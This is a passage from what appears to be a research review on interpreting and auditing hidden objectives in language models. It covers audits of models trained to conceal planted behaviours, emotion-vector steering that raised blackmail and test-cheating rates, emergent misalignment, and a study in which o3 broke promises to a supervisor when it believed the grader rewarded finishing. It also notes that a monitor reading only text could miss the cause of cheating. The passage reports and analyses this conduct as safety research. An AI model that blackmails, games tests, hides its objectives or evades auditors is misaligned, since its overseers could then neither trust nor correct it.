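Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the test on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

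| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| The auditor's side chooses the first words of many varied replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
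| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote the varied inputs. The agent used the same techniques poorly without that help, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that read or edit activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Honesty steering hurt the audits because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

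Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but not in others. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Another model's hidden behaviour was to write the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

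The agent in these audits only has to name the behaviour, and the three best tools use no information from inside the model. A high score is therefore not evidence that anyone has located the internal mechanism behind the behaviour.

The known answers are also less certain than they seem. *AuditBench* includes smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them. Only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour, meaning that they showed it on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and much more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Asking the model cannot replace such checks. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions, for example by agreeing that it had a hidden objective.

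How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. Averaged across all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Objectives that emerge during ordinary training may be harder still to find, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave easily read traces. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), however, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

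### Persona vectors

Whereas audits start with an unknown tendency, persona vectors, introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in July 2025, start with a named trait, such as "evil", "sycophantic" or "prone to making things up". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. An automated process uses the description to write some instructions to show the trait and others to avoid it. The model answers questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations in the two cases. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far new activations lie along this vector, and they can strengthen or suppress it by steering. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that the vectors can also flag training data that would instil a trait.

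Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* how fine-tuning could have the same effect as steering. Some fine-tuning methods can learn to add a constant vector b to the residual stream on every run. If b points along a persona vector, the fine-tuned model is the original model with permanent steering.

A model steered towards "evil" expresses a wish for domination and proposes Hitler as a dinner guest. This could be only a style, since a model can write a villain's lines without choosing actions that serve a villain's goals. Beckmann and Butlin cite two findings that suggest some personas involve more than style. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more thoroughly does not. Another study found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model acted as the usual assistant, this direction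 was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails, but under an evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. A state that ranks possible actions is more like a goal than a style, though detecting it does not establish that it determines what the model does.

### Desperation, calm and cheating

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, and the researchers averaged its activations over each set. From each result, they subtracted the average across all emotions and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

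They tested the vectors on two kinds of temptation. In one, an AI assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, the model has to write a function for adding up a list, but one test demands an impossible speed. The model can cheat by using a shortcut that works only on lists like those in the tests. The vectors had these effects when their size was 5% of the typical size of the residual stream:

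| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The steering effects are unlikely to come from general disturbance, because vectors of equal size had opposite effects. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the released version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. When steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat, its text showed no clear sign of desperation, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed the cause.

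These vectors are hard to classify as either goals or styles, because the task sets the aim, such as passing the tests, and the "desperate" vector affects what the model will do to achieve it.

An emotion vector is active where its emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words and fades elsewhere, so it is not a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation. Their best candidate worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it was most active on passages with little emotional content.

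The model's weights store a lasting tendency to activate certain vectors in certain situations, and training changed this tendency. Just before a reply, vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" were more active in the finished assistant than in the base model, while "playful" and "spiteful" were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

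Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions" and make no claim about feelings. Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that even the functional claim is too strong. In animals, an emotion changes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors have only been shown to influence its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence supports emotion concepts but not complete emotions. The disagreement is about how much a state must do to count as a functional emotion, and it doesn't affect the steering results.

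### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They can use different training data to give several models the same broad tendency, then compare the results.

A 2025 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues suggested that models made misaligned by fine-tuning come to represent misalignment in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that their directions for misalignment had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one direction throughout the network cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. But when researchers removed it only from the output of the weights added in fine-tuning, the rate fell only to 13%. The original network must therefore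 produce much of the signal, in response to other changes that fine-tuning made. All the models started from the same released model, so their similarity may reflect that common origin.

The similarity also depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Models trained on advice or general chat had similar directions, but these had little in common with those of models trained on code. Removing a model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

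Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how far each one's output moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers after Haseeb and Tahir replaced some heads' outputs with those of the original model.

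| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| The model's own top five | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, the copies had 59% to 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but it is limited. The replacement test used only nine prompts, all three models had learned from advice, and the answers that defined the misalignment direction all came from the medical model. An obvious next step is to test a fourth model trained on insecure code.

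Two papers also give different accounts of what fine-tuning changes, though both could be true of the same model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning strengthens existing features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models, and that steering single features could create the misalignment or largely reverse it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. In a misaligned version of Qwen3-235B, activations for different characters varied along fewer dimensions than in the original.

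The tendency itself may not be uniform. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. If the trait includes how the model represents itself, these two groups don't share a functional role, so there is less reason to expect the same internal mechanism to produce the trait in both.

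### Reward-seeking as a role without a known realiser

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's tendency depends on its beliefs about what would serve that tendency, which none of these steering experiments do. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do the task as intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

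Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tune one copy on synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't).

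A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to mention both parties because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, and the training did move the results towards users, but the error makes a small gap between parties harder to interpret in a model whose objective is unknown.

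They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the later models were not simply better at absorbing documents.

The effect also extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise:

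| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both columns. The late model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants, as an objective requires. The test doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The result also applies only to the kinds of task tested, since a model might attend to graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

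The internal mechanism that fills this functional role in o3 is not known. The experiments changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning and measured its behaviour, without examining activations. Højmark and colleagues cite some internal evidence from another model, Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence directly by training contrasting copies of an open model, finding a subspace that may represent the grader's preference, and checking whether ablating it removes the difference in behaviour between the copies.

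### Model, conversation or character

The sentence "the model has this objective" leaves open what "the model" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates:

| Candidate | When it is the same individual |
|---|---|
| The model | Wherever the same weights are in use |
| The virtual instance | Throughout one conversation with one model, on any hardware |
| The thread | Throughout one conversation, even if the service switches models |
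| The instance-persona | While one character is active in one conversation |
| The model-persona | Whenever the same character is active in the same model |

Chalmers favours the thread because it lasts for the whole conversation, while Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. Attention lets each new token draw on the internal states of earlier tokens, including plans such as the word "rabbit" in the couplet. A new model receives only the text and has to compute its own states, so it may plan a different rhyme.

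They also take the two character-based candidates seriously, because they think a character's values are often more coherent than those of a whole conversation. In a small experiment, they started from a conversation that had gradually led Qwen3-32B to present itself as a conscious being. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then edited the stored attention information from the model's earlier replies, shifting it towards the usual assistant character without changing the text. After the edit, the model called itself a "language model" every time. The character therefore persists partly through the model's internal states, as well as through the text.

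The main objection is that memory persists when the character changes halfway through a conversation, so the new character can still draw on everything the old one represented. People usually still consider someone the same person after a brain injury changes their personality, and the same could be true here. Beckmann and Butlin don't try to settle the question.

Whether a state belongs to the model or to a character may differ for each of the states described above. Claude uses the same "desperate" vector for the emotions of users and fictional characters, so the vector belongs to the model as a whole, although the emotion it represents on a given occasion is the speaker's. The direction for favoured tasks also exists in the model as a whole, but its ranking of tasks changes with the character. Reward-seeking grew over a training run and appeared in many separate conversations, which suggests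 that it belongs to the model or to the assistant character. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by repeating the contrastive test while the model plays a different character. If the gap disappeared, the objective would belong to the assistant character rather than to the model as a whole.

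## Comparing the mechanisms found across models and tasks

Studies of different models and tasks often report similar components. Llama, Mistral and Gemma all have early heads that carry a user's opinion, and in Qwen, mostly the same divergence heads matter for tasks about false beliefs, old photographs and Python lists. Other findings differ between models, such as the router asymmetry that appeared in Qwen but not in Mistral or OLMo-2. To decide whether a trait has one realiser or several different ones, researchers need a measurable criterion for when two mechanisms are the same.

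### What two mechanisms can have in common

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. Applied to opinion heads, they look like this:

| Respect | What it would mean for two models' opinion heads |
|---|---|
| Function | In both models, the heads carry the user's stated answer |
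| Development | They appear after a similar amount of training |
| Position | They are at a similar depth |
| Relation | They pass information to the same kinds of later heads |
| Configuration | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Trott regards agreement in function as the minimum. Agreement in the other respects makes it more plausible that the mechanisms, and not only their effects, are alike.

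A list of particular heads can't carry over from one model to another. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model keep track of noun phrases. If someone retrained the model from different random weights, we would have no reason to expect the same two heads to do this, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. A claim about depth could still hold, because the layers run in sequence.

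Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of description. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, information about the user's opinion reaches the last token before information about any answer does, so at a coarse level the three models follow the same algorithm. Answer retrieval begins about halfway through the layers in Llama and Mistral but nearly two thirds of the way through in Gemma, so the depths match only roughly. It makes sense to ask whether a base model and the assistant trained from it use the same heads, because the further training leaves each head in its place, but it makes no sense to ask this of Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

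If two models use the same algorithm, a researcher knows which experiment to repeat in the second one. If the mechanism sits at the same depth in both, she knows which layers to search first. She can reuse a probe or a steering vector only if the models' directions match too, or if she has a rule for converting one model's directions into the other's.

### Overlap, effects and transfer

For two tasks in one model, the simplest measure is the overlap between the sets of components that matter, A and B:

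overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two sets of ten heads with six in common contain 14 distinct heads, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Overlap depends on the sizes of the sets. If each set is a random share p of all the components, the expected overlap is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.01 for sets of 2% and 0.14 for sets of 25%. Unequal sizes limit the overlap, so a set of ten heads that lies entirely inside a set of forty has an overlap of only 0.25.

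Overlap also gives a component that barely passes the cut-off as much weight as one that accounts for most of the effect. Correlating the effects of all components in the two tasks, as Sahin and colleagues did for their three tasks, avoids this problem and needs no cut-off. But a head can have equally large effects in two tasks and still do different things in them. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a shared head may respond to different facts in different tasks, and that its output may affect later components differently.

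Cross-task faithfulness tests function more directly, by measuring how well one task's circuit performs the other task on its own.

Comparing representations between models is harder, because their activation vectors may have different lengths and their axes have nothing to do with each other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing how each model arranges the same set of texts. The experimenter puts one model's activations in a matrix X and the other's in a matrix Y, with one row per text, and subtracts the average row from each. In its linear form, the measure is

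CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose each model represents three users by a single number. If the numbers are −1, 0 and 1 in one model and 2, 0 and −2 in the other, CKA is 1, because the second set is the first one flipped and doubled. If the second model's numbers are 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0.

The last option is to take a probe or an edit from one model or task and apply it to the other. A successful edit is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the second model both contains the representation and responds to it.

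### User vectors in three models

Holmov and colleagues used CKA and transfer to compare the 128-number user vectors they had extracted from three models. Within each model, the vectors for different users point in nearly the same direction, so without the subtraction of the average almost any comparison would look good. After it, the results were:

| Models compared | CKA | Beliefs transferred |
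|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 53% |
| OLMo-3-7B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B to OLMo-3-7B | 0.73 | 54% |
| Baseline | 0.01 | 30% |

The CKA scores are far above a baseline computed by shuffling the data so that the two models' vectors no longer match. But any two competent models will arrange the same conversations partly by subject, so some of the agreement may reflect what the conversations were about rather than what the models inferred about the users. Repeating the calculation on vectors made from the words alone would show how much of the agreement comes from subject matter.

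For the transfer test, Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors for each value of each attribute, such as "male" or "low income", and put each model's averages in a matrix C. They then found the rotation R that best aligned the two sets:

R* = argmin ‖C₁R − C₂‖², subject to RᵀR = I,

along with one overall change of scale. They tested it only where the two models disagreed. If Qwen3 took a user to have a high income and Llama took the same user to have a middle income, they rotated Qwen3's vector into Llama's space and let Llama's probe read it. The probe gave Qwen3's answer in 53% of such cases. With a random rotation, the figure was 30%.

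This is evidence that the two models' vectors have compatible layouts, but it is weaker than "belief transfer" suggests. The experimenters never put the rotated vector into Llama, so it could not have changed Llama's replies. They already had a trained map for writing user vectors into each model, and using it here would test whether the rotated vector has any effect.

The random rotation is also too easy a baseline to beat. In 128 dimensions, a rotation can map any set of equally long, perpendicular vectors exactly onto any other such set of the same size and length. There were at most 44 averages to align, so a fitted rotation could have matched them fairly well even if the models arranged them differently. A better baseline would pair the averages at random, fit a rotation to the wrong pairs, and count how often the probe then gives the wrongly paired value.

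Models that share a layout can also differ in their beliefs and in how edits affect them. The three models had the same most common value for only eight of the 13 attributes. Edits to the perceived sophistication of the user's reasoning worked every time in Llama but only 55% of the time in Qwen3 and 60% in OLMo-3. In Llama, shifting the user's apparent intent towards "benign" cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while random edits and edits to gender cut them to 87%. Holmov and colleagues did not test the influence of intent on refusal in the other two models, where it may be weaker.

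### When and where one kind of head appears

Trott's own experiment used models that differ as little as possible. Pythia is a family of open models that all learned from the same data, and Trott compared four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that started from different random weights. The target was a very simple mechanism, heads that attend from each token to the one just before it. In a sentence of n tokens, where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, a head's score is

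score = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

Trott calculated this score for every head at 16 points in training and followed the highest-scoring head in each model. In all four model sizes, the score began to rise sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores.

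The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they had some tendency to appear in the middle layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because every curve starts low, rises and levels off, and any two curves of that shape will correlate highly. The similar starting point is better evidence. Following only the top head also leaves out how many such heads each model has. Trott classified heads by where they attend, without ablating them, so the study can't establish that they play the same functional role.

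Trott chose a simple mechanism, reasoning that if findings about it did not generalise across models, findings about complicated ones were unlikely to. The best-supported example so far of a mechanism that generalises is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. These heads appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work with a head that attends to the previous token. No one has gathered comparable evidence for any component that tracks beliefs or opinions.

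### Grammar, facts and reasoning

The results of comparing tasks can also depend on the measure. Some neuroscientists think that the human brain has a language network that handles grammar and word meaning but not reasoning or knowledge of the world. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

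Five of their tasks were formal, meaning that they concern the form of language. One was to give the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The other five were functional, and included naming a country's capital, remembering which box holds an apple, and the task about Mary, John and the drink. For each task and model, they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. The medians across pairs of different tasks were:

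| Pair of tasks | Overlap of connections | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit does whose task |

The formal circuits overlap only slightly more with one another than with the functional ones, which suggests that the models have no distinct region for formal language. But when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single neurons.

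Hanna and colleagues reasonably put more trust in cross-task faithfulness, because a circuit scores well on it only if it contains the parts that matter most for the other task. But the median score between formal tasks is only 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The formal tasks are more alike than the rest, but they are still far from sharing one mechanism.

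A few tasks did overlap considerably. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43. The names task, the box task and the object-colour task had an average overlap of 0.27, which makes sense because all three require a model to keep track of who or what goes with what.

Every circuit contained all of the model's feed-forward blocks, but leaving out the connections common to all tasks only lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10. The wording of the functional tasks doesn't explain the remaining overlap either. In Llama, the researchers added arithmetic problems written in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens, and these overlapped with the formal tasks about as much as the other functional tasks did.

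### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani found much higher overlap between tasks, 0.56 with one of their methods, mainly because they compared whole heads and feed-forward blocks rather than the connections between them. In the Gemma 2 models, that method's circuits were almost entirely feed-forward blocks (93.5% in one model and 98.5% in the other). Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them feed-forward blocks, and a circuit with a tenth of the components has about 23. If all 23 were feed-forward blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of them, so the overlap would be at least 0.77 for any pair of tasks.

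Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the names task and the task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani reply that two tasks will also share any components that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks they studied. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning of any text. Researchers who find that two related tasks share components therefore need an unrelated task as a control.

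Addition was the only one of the six tasks for which the components found only in that task's circuit were specialised. Ablating them removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself.

The choice of unit had an even larger effect:

| Unit | Typical share of one example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra damage to a task from ablating its own circuit |
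|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 78% to 89% | 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points |
| Neurons | About 4% | 27 to 29 percentage points |

The ranges cover both search methods. Someone who looked only at heads and blocks could conclude that the model uses one mechanism for everything, but looking only at neurons could suggest that it rarely uses the same mechanism twice, even for two sums. Features from sparse autoencoders didn't resolve this discrepancy in Gemma-2-2B, where they behaved much like neurons.

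Several recent studies report mechanisms that are partly shared across tasks or prompts. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found that searches on different relations between words select different sets of attention heads, but these sets repeatedly contain a common part that transfers from one kind of relation to another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. On average, 73% of the heads that represent the task were the same. They also produced the same outputs, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone. Unrelated tasks often used different heads.

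Transfer between tasks can also come from a shared final step, producing the answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads found with symbolic problems had some effect on problems in ordinary language. The heads might combine evidence in the same way in both, but both kinds of problem required a "yes" or "no", so the heads might just help to produce that answer. According to the paper, neither reuse nor its absence should be presumed in a new setting. The label-swapped prompts in the work on sycophancy are one way to separate answer retrieval from the rest of the computation.

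### Many explanations of one network

Even a single small network can seem to contain many mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations.

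They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. Interchange interventions succeeded every time for 159 different placements of these values among the neurons, including some for each algorithm. These tests therefore gave no basis for saying that the network was running one algorithm rather than the other.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but it stopped falling at about four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so the results don't show how many explanations a language model allows. Given these results, though, anyone who assumes there is just one needs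 to justify that assumption.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a language model as showing strong non-uniqueness on a task if two circuits both stay within a small margin ε of the model's performance and share few connections. Two research teams could then each find a different circuit in the same model and correctly report that theirs is faithful.

The prompts can have a similar effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changed surface features of a task, such as the number of people mentioned, without changing what counted as the right answer. A circuit found on one version was faithful on the others in fewer than half the cases. For some pairs of versions, neither version's circuit worked on the other version, and this happened with the names task in all three models tested. The paper presents these pairs as its best evidence that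 one task can involve several mechanisms. That may be right, but a single version may have many faithful circuits, and the search could have picked one that happened not to work on the other version.

It is also possible to mistake one mechanism for several, because circuits that look different may pass on the same information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study of verb agreement in Gemma 2B, which found that a single direction representing whether the subject is singular or plural drives the choice of verb form in both English and Spanish.

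Incompatible explanations of the same network matter when comparing how different models produce the same trait. Researchers who picked different explanations for two identical networks would report a difference in mechanism where there is none. A comparison between two models should therefore include a second search of each model, with new prompts and a new random start, to show how much the results differ when the mechanism is known to be the same. Méloux and colleagues ask whether such incompatibility matters if the aim is to predict and control a model. Two explanations may then serve equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and predict the same results.

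### Putnam and Fodor on independence from realisers

Philosophers have argued for decades about what would follow if a trait had many realisers. As Polger recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain although their brains are very different, so no single kind of brain state is hunger or pain. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science above basic physics. He argued that if many physical arrangements can realise one psychological kind, psychology has its own subject matter, and its laws don't reduce to those of neuroscience.

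In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept one conclusion that people have drawn from multiple realizability, that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but reject another, that psychologists can ignore the brain. They compare this with chess, which people can play with carved pieces, with coconuts or on a screen. Someone who knows the rules doesn't need to examine the pieces. But someone working out the rules by watching can learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape, since this suggests that they all move in the same way.

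Suppose a company has trained a probe to detect when one model represents its user as mistaken, and wants to use it on a new model. If Putnam and Fodor are right that different mechanisms can fill the same functional role, a behavioural test based on that role will still make sense for the new model, whatever it has inside. But the probe reads the mechanism that fills the role in the first model, and the new model may have a different one, so the probe isn't guaranteed to work.

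McGrath and Russin's point still gives the company a reason to study the first model closely, because researchers have to work out the rules that define a trait. No definition of "tracks the user's belief" distinguished proposing an answer from merely expressing doubt until experiments on opinion and pushback heads suggested that the difference matters. Researchers can add that distinction to the specification for the next model, even if that model's heads are nothing like Llama's.

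### Kim on unreliable generalisations

Jaegwon Kim thought that variety among realisers is a bigger problem than Putnam and Fodor allowed. His best-known example is jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who examines a thousand samples of jade and finds them all green might conclude that jade is green, but if every sample was jadeite, they are no evidence about nephrite. Kim concluded that a kind with unlike realisers can't support reliable generalisations, because finding something in one realiser gives no reason to expect it in another.

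This would mean that 99% accuracy for the company's probe on Llama, or on ten models of the Llama family, is no evidence about Gemma if Gemma's realiser is of a different kind. Kim's argument applies fully to the probe because the probe relies on facts that the role leaves open, including the layer, the direction and the threshold. The argument doesn't apply to generalisations that are part of the role, since these hold whatever the realiser is. For example, any state that counts as tracking the user's belief has to change when the user changes her mind.

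In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lie detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another worked reasonably well in Llama models, though with more false alarms than detectors trained on the test dataset. In Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. Each model had its own detector, so it was the training method that didn't carry over from Llama to Qwen. Qwen may have a different mechanism for lying, but it may also represent the same thing less clearly, or the change of dataset may have shifted its activations further from the old threshold.

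### Doubts about how common variety is

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro accept that a mental kind could have many realisers but doubt that this is common. Many apparent cases are as doubtful as that of the rewired ferrets, and so is much of the evidence that language models realise the same kind in different ways.

If they are right about language models, detectors should often transfer across models and tasks, and some do. *Rift* (2026) reports that a linear probe for deception transferred between model families, between lies told in a role-play and in a bluffing game, and between languages. The evidence for languages is the best controlled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise requests a model should refuse still worked on models distilled from the original ones, in all four families tested.

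In that second study, the angle between the two models' own directions for harmful requests poorly predicted whether the old probe would work. Similarity scores in general can mislead in this way, because two directions can be far apart and still separate the same examples, just as many different lines can divide two well-separated groups of points. The only reliable way to learn whether a probe transfers is to test it on the new model.

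The test also needs the same controls as any probe. On one set of prompts, the probes clearly did better than a classifier given only the words, but on another the advantage was much smaller. The probes did worst on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and each new dataset required a new threshold. Since the study didn't measure the models' behavior, it doesn't show whether they use the direction when they refuse.

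Distilled models are also an easy case for transfer, because they inherit most of their internal organisation from the model they come from. Transfer to them is therefore weak evidence that unrelated models share mechanisms. Transfer between separately trained families is better evidence, but there is less of it.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that different species share brain areas, and hence brain states, because neuroscientists identify areas partly by their function. McGrath and Russin reply that if function alone decided what counts as a prefrontal cortex, a computer could have one. All realisers would then be "the same", but only because the term no longer referred to anything physical. The term "opinion head" carries this risk because researchers pick out such heads by their effects. Finding them in more models shows that the role is common, but does not show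 whether its realisers are alike. Evidence of that has to come from something other than the definition, such as the heads' depth, when they form in training, their connections to other heads, or whether an edit transfers between models.

### What a detector needs from the new model

The company has several ways to proceed, and each depends on a different kind of sameness:

| What it carries over | What the two models must share | Evidence so far |
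|---|---|---|
| The probe, unchanged | Nearly the same activation axes | Works from base models to distilled ones |
| The probe, after a fitted rotation | A similar arrangement of representations | User vectors from one model give the expected reading in another 53% to 54% of the time |
| The recipe for training a probe | A readable state somewhere in the network | Lie detectors transfer between datasets tolerably in Llama, with many false alarms in Qwen |
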